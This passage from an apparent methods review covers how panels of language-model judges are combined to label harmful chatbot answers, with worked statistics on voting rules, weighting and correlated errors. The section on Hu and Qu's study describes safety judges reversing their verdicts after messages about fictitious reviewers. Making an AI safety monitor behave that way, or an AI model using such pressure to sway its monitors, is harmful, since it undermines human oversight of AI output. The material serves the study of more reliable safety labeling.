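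The threshold of four also depended on human labels. Jain and colleagues chose it by comparing thresholds on feedback that people had already checked, and they acknowledge that choosing the best threshold requires such a sample. On held-out data with missing verdicts left as they were, the rule's largest error was 4.4 points. A regression that used human labels to correct for each judge's bias reduced the largest error to 1.2 points.

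The judges of database queries in *Vibe Coding on Trial* also approved too many. Six models each wrote a query for each of 82 requests, and the same six models then judged all 492 queries. Ullah and Serwadda formed all 63 possible committees of one to six judges and accepted a query only if the whole committee approved it. They scored the committees' verdicts by running the queries, counting a query as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten different databases.

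Some single judges approved nearly every correct query but also more than 60 percent of the wrong ones. The best committees of two or three still approved almost all correct queries, along with somewhat less than 60 percent of the wrong ones. Committees of four or five approved few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones.

The choice of models in a committee mattered as well as its size. Committees with both of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were often among the best for their size, while those with Gemma 3 or Code Llama 34B tended to rank near the bottom. The ranking also depended on which model's queries the committee judged. Committees with a strong model tended to judge that model's queries well, but Code Llama was no better than chance at judging its own.

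The false-acceptance rates were probably calculated from few items. Five of the six models answered almost every request correctly, so most of the wrong queries must have come from the sixth. A committee's score may therefore largely reflect how well it detects that model's mistakes.

Ullah and Serwadda chose unanimous approval over majority voting partly because judges make correlated errors, which a majority can amplify. They tested no other rule. Unanimous approval accepts fewer wrong queries than a majority of the same judges would, but it is a union of the judges' flags, so it also works less well when they make the same mistakes.

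### Majority votes on harmful answers

For harmful answers, the largest published comparison varies the panel and keeps the rule fixed. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *HeteroGuard*, sent 5,000 prompts to five chatbots and had small models of 4 to 9 billion parameters judge the answers. They formed all 20 possible trios from six such judges and flagged an answer if at least two of the three did. For comparison, they also took a majority of three runs of a single judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The figures for the mixed trios are medians:

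| Chatbot | Harmful answers (approximate) | Recall, mixed trio | False-positive rate, mixed trio | Precision, mixed trio | Recall, Llama three times | False-positive rate, Llama three times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-4-9B | 8% | 43.6% | 3.5% | 52.5% | 49.6% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 4% | 41.4% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 51.4% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 1% | 21.6% | 2.9% | 8.6% | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6% | 49.5% | 10.8% | 23.1% | 37.9% | 4.8% |
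| Qwen3.5-9B | 6% | 68.2% | 12.9% | 27.0% | 36.6% | 4.8% |

The mixed trios missed more than half of the harmful answers from four of the five chatbots. Their false-positive rate was lowest on phi-4's answers, but so was their precision, because only about 1 percent of those answers were harmful.

On the two GLM chatbots, mixing judges improved precision but lowered recall, by 6 points on one and 10 on the other. Chen and colleagues argue that the panel didn't simply become more cautious about flagging, but some of the precision gain could come from flagging fewer answers. On the two Qwen chatbots, the mixed trios had higher recall and more false alarms. On phi-4, Llama caught 9 points more of the harmful answers at nearly the same false-positive rate. The results don't establish that a mixed panel beats repeated votes from one judge at the same false-positive rate.

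The number of flags is still a useful guide to risk. The share of harmful answers rose with each additional flag, with the largest increase from one flag to two. The medians imply that about 1 to 5 percent of answers with zero or one flag were harmful, compared with 9 to 53 percent of answers with two or three. The running example shows the same pattern when errors are independent.

An intersection would have lost some clear cases. One chatbot gave step-by-step advice on complying with a police officer who was coercing someone sexually at gunpoint. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 flagged the answer, but Llama did not. The votes split the same way on a story in which girls humiliate a boy, where all three Llama runs missed the harm.

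The reference labels came from a larger model, Qwen3-235B. Chen and colleagues compared its labels on 100 answers with those of another frontier model, although they call this "human validation" in one figure. The two models agreed on 99 answers, but Qwen3-235B had labeled only nine of the 100 harmful, so the check provides little evidence about how reliably it recognizes harm. One of the six judges also belongs to the Qwen family, so the scoring may miss mistakes that this judge shares with the reference model.

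Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, gave six open models items from six safety datasets and scored the models' answers against the datasets' own labels. Working alone, the models wrongly flagged an average of 36.4 percent of the harmless items. The rate is high partly because some of these items were written to look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Requiring a majority of at least four of the six models to flag an item lowered the rate to 21.6 percent.

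If the models' errors had been independent, the majority's rate would have been 8.6 percent. The models' false alarms had an average correlation of 0.33, which is within the usual range for question answering and is one of the few such figures for safety labels. The beta-binomial model from the running example predicts about 27 percent. This estimate is too high, probably because the beta-binomial model treats the six language models as equally strict, but it is much closer than 8.6 percent.

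### Votes cast after seeing other votes

Hu and Qu then asked each model about the same items again, adding a message about what six fictitious reviewers thought. In one version all six gave the wrong label, and in another all six abstained.

| Harmless items | Average model's false-positive rate | Majority's false-positive rate | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judged alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
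| After six reviewers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| After six reviewers say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

With no mention of other reviewers, all six models labeled a question about the best way to gut a fish as safe. All six flagged it when told that other reviewers had found it unsafe. With that message, the majority vote flagged every harmless item across the six datasets. Even a message saying that the reviewers had abstained doubled the majority vote's false alarms.

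Given the wrong message, five of the six models flagged nearly everything, as some already had, while Qwen2.5-32B was mostly unaffected. Four flags make a majority, so those five models can produce one without Qwen2.5-32B, but an intersection needs all six. If five models flag all the harmless items and the average rate is 87.5 percent, the sixth flags 25 percent of them, and the intersection's false-positive rate would also be 25 percent.

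Messages that called an item safe had less effect. Models that had flagged an item changed their verdict 17 percent of the time when the reviewers disagreed, compared with 75 percent for models that had passed one. As a result, wrong messages raised the majority's miss rate only from 6.3 to 7.7 percent. An intersection would do much worse, because Qwen2.5-7B changed its verdict in response to 96 percent of the messages that called an item safe.

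A majority vote can also add misses. Hu and Qu also tested a message in which a single senior reviewer called a harmful item safe. Qwen2.5-7B then reversed its verdict on 99 percent of the harmful items it had caught, Llama on 76 percent, and two other models on about a third each. The remaining two never reversed theirs. If the reversals were independent across models, a majority vote would miss about 44 percent of the harmful items that all six had caught before the message.

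These messages were deliberately wrong, whereas real labelers are right most of the time, so sharing their votes would usually do less damage. Among newer models, GPT-4.1 mini changed its verdict on 8 to 20 percent of harmless items, depending on the dataset, and GPT-5.4 mini on 12 to 58 percent. Asking the model to think independently did not reliably undo the effect. It restored 44 percent of the changed verdicts for Qwen2.5-7B, the only model with enough of them to measure.

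The simplest protection is to have each labeler vote without seeing the others' votes. In the paracetamol panel, labeler C flags the harmless Tylenol answer, but A and B outvote it. If A and B read C's objection first, one of them might flag the answer too, and the majority would then be wrong.

### Why the studies favor different rules

Majority voting was too lenient in Jain and colleagues' study, but in Hu and Qu's experiment the majority flagged a fifth of the harmless items even without outside influence. The results are compatible because the labelers in the two studies err in opposite directions.

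Suppose a judge flags 20 percent of invalid comments and 4 percent of valid ones, roughly like the judges of Jain and colleagues. Its flag is five times as likely on an invalid comment as on a valid one. Its approval is much weaker evidence, because it approves 80 percent of invalid comments and 96 percent of valid ones. One flag therefore outweighs about eight approvals. If errors are independent, misses and false alarms are equally bad, and 7.6 percent of the comments are invalid, the best rule is to reject a comment when at least 3 of 14 judges flag it.

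After reading that others had abstained, Hu and Qu's models flagged about 92 percent of harmful items and 56.5 percent of harmless ones. At these rates, one approval outweighs three flags, and with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, the same calculation requires 5 flags out of 6 to label an item harmful. Correlated errors would change both thresholds, but a rule close to union should still suit labelers that rarely flag, and one close to intersection should suit those that flag too much.

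How a study counts unusable answers can also push the result either way. Sanghera and colleagues counted them as votes to include a paper, which protects recall. Chen and colleagues counted them as "safe", which avoids false alarms but can hide harmful answers.

Neither of the two experiments on harmful content reports union and intersection alongside majority, so the best evidence on all three rules comes from mathematical proofs. The choice of rule could matter a great deal for safety labels. Han and Takahashi chose a majority of three judges over a rule that needed only one vote, but made that choice without human labels. Their judges all gave the same label on only 22.4 percent of about 276,000 items. The agreement rates for each pair imply that all three judges gave different labels on about 6 percent of the items. Those items had no majority, so a fixed order of priority based on the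 judges' size settled the label.

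## Weighting and modeling the labelers instead of counting votes

A k-of-n rule gives every labeler's flag the same weight, although some flags are much stronger evidence than others. In Grayzel's experiment, Gemma was about 15 times as likely to fail a bad proof as a good one, while DeepSeek was about 5 times as likely. A rule that weights each flag by how strong the evidence is can do better than any k-of-n rule, provided the developer knows the labelers' error rates and the errors don't overlap too much.

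### Adding up the evidence in each vote

A flag from a labeler with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* is *r*/*f* times as likely on a harmful item as on a harmless one, so it multiplies the odds of harm by *r*/*f*. An approval multiplies them by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*), which is below 1 for any labeler better than chance. If errors are independent, the factors from all the labelers multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With the base rate π and the costs *c*ₘ of a miss and *c*_f of a false alarm, the best rule flags an item if

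log(π / (1 − π)) + *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ > log(*c*_f / *c*ₘ),

where *s*ᵢ is log(*r*ᵢ/*f*ᵢ) if labeler *i* flags the item and log((1 − *r*ᵢ)/(1 − *f*ᵢ)) if it does not. These terms are called log-likelihood ratios. A missing verdict adds zero, so garbled output no longer counts for either side.

Suppose labeler A still catches 80 percent of harmful answers but now flags only 1 percent of harmless ones. B and C are lax: each catches 70 percent of harmful answers and flags 30 percent of harmless ones. A's flag multiplies the odds of harm by 80 and its approval by 0.20. For B and C the factors are 2.3 and 0.43. At a 2 percent base rate, 10,000 answers divide up like this:

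| Flagged by | Harmful | Harmless | Chance of harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, B and C | 78 | 9 | 90% |
| A and one other | 67 | 41 | 62% |
| A only | 14 | 48 | 23% |
| B and C only | 20 | 873 | 2.2% |
| B or C only | 17 | 4,075 | 0.4% |
| Nobody | 4 | 4,754 | 0.1% |

An answer that only A flags is ten times as likely to be harmful as one that only B and C flag. In the second case, A's approval almost cancels out their flags, so the chance of harm stays near the base rate.

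If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best rule flags an answer when A and at least one other labeler flag it. This rule makes 104 errors. Intersection, the best of the counting rules, makes 130, and majority makes 958. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to follow A and ignore the other two.

The sum turns back into a count when the labelers are alike. Changing labeler *i*'s approval to a flag raises the sum by

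*w*ᵢ = log(*r*ᵢ(1 − *f*ᵢ) / ((1 − *r*ᵢ)*f*ᵢ)),

a weight that Balasubramanian and colleagues derive in the same form. Equal weights give a k-of-n rule, and somewhat unequal ones can too, as long as any *k* flags are enough to pass the threshold and no *k* − 1 flags are. In the altered panel A's weight is 6.0, while B and C together have only 3.4.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) works out how accurate a labeler has to be to outvote all the others. The paper assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, and that both labels are equally common. A labeler that is right 84.5 percent of the time then carries as much weight as two that are right 70 percent of the time. To match four labelers that are right 70 percent of the time, it would have to be right 97 percent of the time.

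Many published weights are based only on accuracy. For example, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) weights each model by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its accuracy. This is correct when a model is equally likely to err on either label, but safety labelers rarely are. Each labeler in the original running example is 94.7 percent accurate, which gives both flags and approvals a weight of 2.9. An approval should have a weight of only 1.6, given the labeler's actual error rates. For an answer with two flags and one approval, the accuracy weights give a 27 percent chance of harm, but the true chance is 52 percent.

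### Estimating error rates without reference labels

The likelihood-ratio rule requires each labeler's recall and false-positive rate, which a developer would normally measure on labeled items. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate them from the votes alone:

1. Guess how likely each item is to be harmful, for instance from the share of labelers that flag it.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate the base rate and each labeler's error rates.
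3. Use those rates in the likelihood-ratio rule to update the guesses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Here is one round with six answers:

| Answer | A | B | C | First guess | After one round |
|---:|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | flag | flag | flag | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 2 | flag | flag | – | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 3 | – | – | flag | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | – | – | flag | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 5 | – | – | – | 0.00 | 0.03 |
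| 6 | – | – | – | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The first guesses add up to 2.33 harmful answers and 3.67 harmless ones. A flagged answers 1 and 2, which together count as 1.67 harmful answers and 0.33 harmless ones. Its estimated recall is therefore 1.67/2.33 = 0.71 and its false-positive rate is 0.33/3.67 = 0.09. B voted the same way, so it gets the same rates. C also has a recall of 0.71, but its false-positive rate is 1.33/3.67 = 0.36.

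For answer 2, the odds of harm start at 2.33/3.67 = 0.64. The flags from A and B each multiply them by 7.9, and C's approval multiplies them by 0.45. The final odds are 17.6, or a probability of 0.95.

In the next round C looks worse, with a recall of 0.55 and a false-positive rate of 0.47, because the new guesses agree with A and B. After a few more rounds the estimates settle, with A and B estimated to make no mistakes and C to do no better than chance.

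That may be correct, but the votes would look the same if B were a copy of A and C were the only careful labeler. B's vote would then add no information, and the first round should have given answer 2 a probability of 0.69 instead of 0.95. Dawid and Skene's method assumes independent errors, so it counts the matching votes from A and B as two separate pieces of evidence. It then uses that agreement to raise its estimate of their accuracy, which gives them more weight in the next round. Labelers that make the same mistakes can therefore outweigh the rest of the panel.

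A rule that uses the judges' true error rates can still choose the wrong label if it assumes that the judges are independent. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a panel of three judges, two of which usually vote alike. For one combination of votes, the likelihood-ratio rule with the correct error rates gives one label a probability of 97 percent. Accounting for the dependence between the judges lowers that probability to 4 percent. This combination is rare, so over all items in the example the rule is right about 84 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the best possible rule.

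### Kohli's comparison

Kohli tested whether better weights could make up for correlated errors in his panel of nine models. Besides majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method, he tried weighting each model by its accuracy, and choosing weights from the correlations between the models' errors, much as an investor spreads money over stocks that don't fall together. Both of these need reference labels. The table gives the percentage of items labeled correctly:

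| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Accuracy weights | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Correlation weights | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single model | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Prediction for independent voters | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Kohli measures how far each method closes the gap between majority voting and the prediction for independent voters. Dawid-Skene closed 11 percent of the gap on AlphaNLI, the most that either it or the accuracy weights achieved, but did worse than majority voting on MNLI. The correlation weights closed 21 percent of the gap on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI, so Kohli considers them unstable.

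Kohli concludes that the problem is the correlation between votes, not how they are combined. But MNLI is a weaker test of accuracy weighting than it looks, because the nine models were right on between 64 and 72 percent of items and so had nearly equal weights. Four votes at the best model's weight would total 2.87 and five at the worst model's would total 3.22, so the weights could never overturn a majority of five. They couldn't overturn a smaller plurality either, and could only break ties, which occurred in just 11 of 1,000 items. The log-odds weights of Ai and colleagues would not have changed this.

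On SNLI, where the best model beat the panel by 6.5 points, steeper weights might have helped more. Kohli did not try them.

### Modeling the shared mistakes

Balasubramanian and colleagues also try to estimate the dependence between labelers from the votes. They add a term to the sum for each pair of labelers, so that agreement between two that usually vote alike counts for less. They fit the model without reference labels, using the same kind of repeated guessing as Dawid and Skene. With six labelers, accuracy on toxic comments was 79 percent, compared with 72 percent for weights that assume independence and 69 percent for a plain majority. On two other tasks, the pair terms raised accuracy by 7 and 8 points over the independent weights.

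These gains are larger than Kohli thought possible, but he did not test a method of this kind. The toxicity test used equal numbers of comments from four levels of human agreement about toxicity, so it gives little evidence of how the method performs on traffic in which harm is rare. The pair terms also need a lot of data, and the toxicity result relied on 3,000 unlabeled comments.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, look for hidden factors that move many judges' scores up or down together. They treat one factor as the quality being judged and the others as shared biases, such as a preference for long answers. They tested two versions on panels of 11 to 20 small models. Two of the datasets concern safety:

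| | Toxic comments | Which of two answers is safer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Majority | 69.1% | 69.8% |
| Dawid-Skene | 73.5% | 54.8% |
| CARE, matrix version | 77.8% | 69.0% |
| CARE, tensor version | 74.9% | 73.1% |

Dawid-Skene gained 4 points on one dataset and lost 15 on the other, where it was barely better than guessing. A dominant group of similar judges could cause such a loss, but Zhao and colleagues don't investigate why it happened. Without reference labels, a developer would have trouble telling whether Dawid-Skene would help or hurt.

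CARE did better than majority voting on most datasets, but which version of CARE did better varied by dataset. On a set of preferences from Reddit users, the matrix version scored 54.3 percent and majority voting scored 62.6. CARE must also identify which hidden factor is quality, which can be difficult. By default, the matrix version picks the factor that most strongly influences the judges overall. If nearly all the judges prefer apologetic answers, as in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's test, that factor could be the apology. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor when this is a risk.

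### Keeping weak labelers and calibrating the result

Developers can also use human labels to calibrate the panel's probabilities, adjusting them until they match how often the answers are harmful. With the running example's original labelers and an error correlation of 0.4, weights that assume independence give an answer with two flags a 52 percent chance of harm, when only 12 percent of such answers are harmful. A developer with enough labeled answers could replace these probabilities with the observed shares. This changes which answers pass a given risk threshold, but not how they rank by risk.

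Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, asks whether developers should drop weak judges or keep them and calibrate the whole panel. Li tests panels of 38 to 174 judges on four benchmarks in which judges choose the better of two answers. Li scores the probabilities by log loss, which is 0 for certainty about the right answer and 0.69 for always predicting 50 percent.

Before calibration, dropping judges worked better than weighting all of them. On JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers, the three best judges were right on 80.3 percent of pairs and the full panel of 38 on 73.9 percent, using weights that assume independent errors. A plain majority was right on 70.4 percent, so the weights helped. But the full panel's log loss was 1.22, worse than always saying 50 percent. The panel gave at least 90 percent confidence to 87 percent of the pairs and was right on only 78 percent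 of those. Overlapping errors would produce this overconfidence.

After calibration the order reversed, and the full panel had a lower log loss than the top three or top five judges on all four benchmarks. On JudgeBench, for example, its log loss was 0.016, against 0.019 for the top five. The only smaller panel to beat it was the top ten, by a small margin on one benchmark.

The calibrated results are doubtful. Calibration raised the full panel's accuracy on JudgeBench from 74.1 to 99.9 percent but barely changed the order of the scores. Adjusting probabilities shouldn't make a panel nearly perfect at telling good answers from bad. Most likely, almost every pair was coded with the same correct label, so always predicting that label would have scored just as well. If so, the small differences in log loss are weak evidence of which panel is better.

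The theoretical argument for keeping weak judges is sounder. Someone who knew exactly how the votes relate to the truth could always ignore a useless judge, so adding one can't make the best possible probabilities worse. A judge that is right 30 percent of the time is as informative as one that is right 70 percent of the time, because the rule can reverse its votes. In practice, a developer has to estimate these relationships, and each added judge means more numbers to estimate.

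### Limiting the damage from one bad score

When labelers return scores, panels usually average them, so one misread score can distort the result. Suppose three labelers give an answer harm scores of 7, 8 and 9 out of 10, but a program can't read the last one and records a 0. The average falls from 8 to 5, while the median falls only to 7. Acharya and colleagues found unreadable outputs in 0.6 percent of cases on one dataset and 3.4 percent on another. The rate for the smallest model was 33 percent.

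The RoPoLL method replaces the average with the geometric median. When each judge gives several scores, for instance for correctness and clarity, those scores define a point. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' points. It can reduce the influence of a judge whose scores are each plausible but unusual in combination. Taking a separate median for each score would miss that unusual combination.

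Acharya and colleagues replaced 30 percent of the scores from a panel of three small models with random extremes. The typical error on a scale from 0 to 4 was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. Without added corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4 percent higher than the average's. RoPoLL's largest advantage, a factor of up to 540, came from injected scores that were mostly far outside the permitted range, so a simple range check would have removed most of them.

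With three judges, the geometric median can withstand one bad score but not two. It also offers no protection if most of the judges are biased in the same direction. For yes-or-no votes, the median is the same as the majority vote, so a panel of three that already takes a majority vote gains nothing from RoPoLL.

### How many labels the methods need

| Method | Reference labels needed | What it can correct | What it cannot correct |
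|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio weights | Enough to measure each labeler's recall and false-positive rate | Differences in accuracy | Shared mistakes |
| Dawid-Skene | None | Differences in accuracy, if errors are nearly independent | A bloc that errs together |
| Pair terms, CARE | None, or a few to identify the quality factor | Shared mistakes that leave a pattern in the votes | A bias so common that it looks like quality |
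| Calibration | A sample from the traffic the panel will label | Overconfident probabilities | A poor ranking of items |
| Geometric median | None | Bad scores from a minority of judges | Bad scores from most judges |

Dawid-Skene's 15-point loss shows that even methods that work without reference labels need some to check their results. The main difficulty is getting enough harmful items. Li reports that calibration starts to work with about 30 labeled pairs, but if 2 percent of answers are harmful, a random sample of 30 would usually include at most one.

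A random sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 20 harmful ones. If the precise labeler A caught 16 of them and flagged 10 of the 980 harmless answers, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be 58 to 92 percent for its recall and 0.6 to 1.9 percent for its false-positive rate. A's flag could multiply the odds of harm by about 31 to 166. If A flagged no harmless answers in the sample, the estimated factor would be infinite. Li avoids such extremes by adding one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to each judge's record.

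The sample would still be large enough to show that A should get more weight than the other two. Even at the low end of both intervals, a flag from A alone is stronger evidence of harm than flags from B and C without A.

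## Whether agreement between models shows that a label is correct

Because labeled items are expensive to collect, developers are tempted to take agreement between labelers as proof that a label is correct. If three models from three companies all give an answer the same label, the label is probably right. This argument has three premises:

- Each labeler is better than chance on this kind of item, meaning that it flags harmful items more often than harmless ones.
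- The labelers' errors are independent given the true label.
- The labelers answer the same question that the reference label answers.

If all three conditions hold, agreement is strong evidence that the label is correct. In the running example, where 2 percent of answers are harmful, three flags raise the chance that an answer is harmful to 99 percent, and three approvals lower it to about 0.02 percent. If the labelers' errors have a correlation of 0.4, three flags raise the chance only to 51 percent.

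In the correlated case, 99.8 percent of the answers that all three models label "harmless" are harmless. But 98 percent of all answers are harmless, so nearly all unanimous "harmless" labels are correct mostly because harmful answers are rare.

### When a premise fails

Labelers that do well overall can do little better than chance on one kind of item. Suppose users have found a way to disguise harmful requests, and each of three labelers catches only 10 percent of the harmful answers and flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. If half of the answers to such requests are harmful, three independent approvals lower the chance of harm only from 50 to 46 percent. With the running example's usual rates, they would lower it to about 1 percent, and the votes alone don't show which rates apply.

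Models can also agree on a wrong answer. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares groups of simulated participants on a well-known reasoning task and on a disguised task with the same structure. On the well-known task, models in reasoning mode mostly agreed even when they couldn't see each other's answers, which fits the idea that they already knew the solution. On the disguised task they also agreed, but mostly on wrong answers.

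The premise that the labelers are answering the right question is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a policy counts dosing advice as harmful unless it comes with a disclaimer, but three labelers all treat the policy as a ban on dangerous doses. A chatbot tells someone that 1,000 mg of extra-strength Tylenol is fine and adds no disclaimer, so the answer is harmful under the policy. All three labelers check the dose, find it safe and approve the answer. Their facts are right, and their explanations would sound sensible to anyone who didn't check them against the policy. A fourth model with the same prompt would probably approve the answer too. The prompt needs to be rewritten, but adding more votes wouldn't reveal that.

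In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four chatbots reply. A good reply would acknowledge that information was missing or ask for it. Four model judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, rated the replies, and clinicians rated a sample of 50. The model judges approved between 66 and 84 percent of that sample, while the stricter of two independent clinicians approved 52 percent.

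The other independent clinician approved 70 percent, so part of the gap depends on whose standard counts as correct. A majority of the three raters, including Afrasyab, approved 54 percent. Some deletions also failed, leaving a question that a chatbot could still answer. On the 28 replies where Afrasyab judged that important clinical information really was missing, the gap between the judges and the human majority grew from 21 to 29 percentage points. Poorly constructed items therefore don't seem to explain the judges' leniency, although Afrasyab was checking his own materials.

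The two judges in *CulturalRiddles* (2026) shared about two thirds of their errors. Each rejected 25 to 29 percent of the valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5 percent of the answers that were simply correct. The judges seem to have graded each answer on whether it matched the listed solution instead of whether it solved the riddle.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

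Papers often report agreement statistics as evidence that their labels are reliable. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of items on which two labelers give the same label. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the raw agreement and *P*ₑ is the expected agreement. If the two labelers flag shares *q*₁ and *q*₂ of the items, then

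*P*ₑ = *q*₁*q*₂ + (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂).

Goel and colleagues use a measure with the same form as kappa, but with the labelers' accuracies in place of their flag rates. Because kappa uses flag rates, it needs no reference labels, but it also can't distinguish a shared correct label from a shared mistake.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

Here *D*ₒ is how often two labels of the same item differ, and *D*ₑ is how often two labels drawn at random from all the labels would differ. Alpha works with any number of labelers, with missing labels and with rating scales, where it can count a large difference as worse than a small one. If two labelers flag equally often, alpha and kappa are nearly equal on a large sample.

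The table shows what happens to two labelers from the running example, with independent errors, as harm becomes rarer. Their recall stays at 0.80 and their false-positive rate at 0.05.

| Base rate | Raw agreement | Kappa | Accuracy of each labeler | Precision of each labeler |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 | 88% | 94% |
| 10% | 88% | 0.46 | 94% | 64% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.18 | 95% | 25% |
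| 0.2% | 90% | 0.02 | 95% | 3% |

At a 2 percent base rate, each labeler approves 93.5 percent of the answers, so the two would agree on 88 percent of them even if each approved answers at random at that rate. The observed agreement is 90 percent, which is barely higher. Among answers that at least one of the two flags, both flag only 13 percent.

In a small sample, kappa can be 0 even when two raters almost always agree. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked whether 100 edits had changed the intended feature of a text. One answered yes every time and the other 98 times. They agreed on 98 percent of the edits, but the agreement expected by chance is also 98 percent (1 × 0.98 + 0 × 0.02), so kappa is 0. Alpha is −0.01.

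Papers interpret such values differently. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and human annotators checked coding agents for several kinds of violation. Kappa was 0.85 for one kind but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare kinds, and the paper attributes these low values largely to rarity. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) treats a similar pattern as real disagreement. On one question, three models marked nearly every answer "false" but disagreed on which few were "true". Both explanations can be correct, and the data can't separate them when there are only a handful of positive labels. Counting the items that both labelers flagged and those that only one flagged is more informative than either statistic.

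Vishnubhotla and colleagues report both raw agreement and alpha. They translated answers about regulated professional advice and automated decisions into five languages and checked whether each judge gave the same safety verdict on the original and all five translations. Command A's verdicts matched 98.7 percent of the time, with an alpha of 0.09. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts matched only 80 percent of the time, but its alpha was 0.58 because it used both labels often enough that chance explained less of the agreement. GPT-4o-mini, which had also written the answers, gave every answer the same verdict, so its raw agreement was 100 percent and its alpha was undefined.

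A high kappa doesn't prove that labelers are accurate either. If the errors of the two labelers in the table have a correlation of 0.4 in each class, their kappa at a 2 percent base rate rises from 0.18 to 0.51 because they make more of the same mistakes, although neither has become more accurate. A developer who picked labelers for their high kappa would then get a worse panel. Afrasyab's judges had a kappa of 0.65 with each other, using a version for several raters, but only 0.20 to 0.43 with the human majority.

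### One model agreeing with itself

Agreement among repeated answers from one model is weaker evidence than agreement between models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) distinguishes self-consistency, which takes the most common answer after asking one model many times, from cross-model consensus, which takes the most common answer from a panel of different models. Repeated sampling shows how consistently a model gives an answer. A model with its randomness turned off would give the same answer almost every time, whether or not it was right.

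Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how well a model's agreement with itself predicts correctness. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants ran three of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They drew 50 answers per question in each run, for 265,000 answers in total. For each set of 50, Ding recorded the share that matched the most common answer and whether that answer was correct.

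The rank correlation between self-agreement and correctness was positive for every model and prompt, but it was only 0.20 to 0.38 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.31 to 0.59 on the mathematics problems. This difference makes sense, because wrong answers to the mathematics problems can be spread over a thousand numbers, while multiple-choice answers are limited to four letters. A safety label has only two options, so any two wrong labels for the same item will agree.

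High self-agreement was a poor guarantee on the science questions:

| Model | Results with at least 80% self-agreement | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three, was the most consistent. When at least 80 percent of its answers agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48 percent of the time (confidence interval 40 to 56 percent). It was wrong on 52 percent of the science questions overall, so Ding could learn almost nothing about whether an answer was correct from the model's agreement with itself. On 28 percent of the questions, it was confidently wrong for every participant who ran it, even though their prompts differed.

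Part of this consistency came from the models' tendency to pick options in certain positions in the list. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 of the questions, the content of the most common answer stayed the same on only 56 percent of them for GPT-4.1 and 35 percent for GPT-4.1 mini. Someone who samples a safety labeler repeatedly could vary the order of the two labels in the prompt to check whether its answers still agree.

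The GPT-4.1 models date from April 2025, so their error rates may not apply to current models. Ding also ran a smaller check on later Claude models, using 48 of the science questions with 10 answers each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80 percent self-agreement on 88 percent of the questions, and 36 percent of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent, but only 20 percent of its answers that met the same threshold were wrong. In both families, the most consistent model was not the one whose consistent answers were most often correct.

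The Claude answers also allowed Ding to test agreement across companies, on 46 questions that GPT-4.1 had answered too. He compared how often two models chose the same wrong option with how often they would have by chance, given how often each picks each letter when wrong:

| GPT-4.1 and | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
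| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

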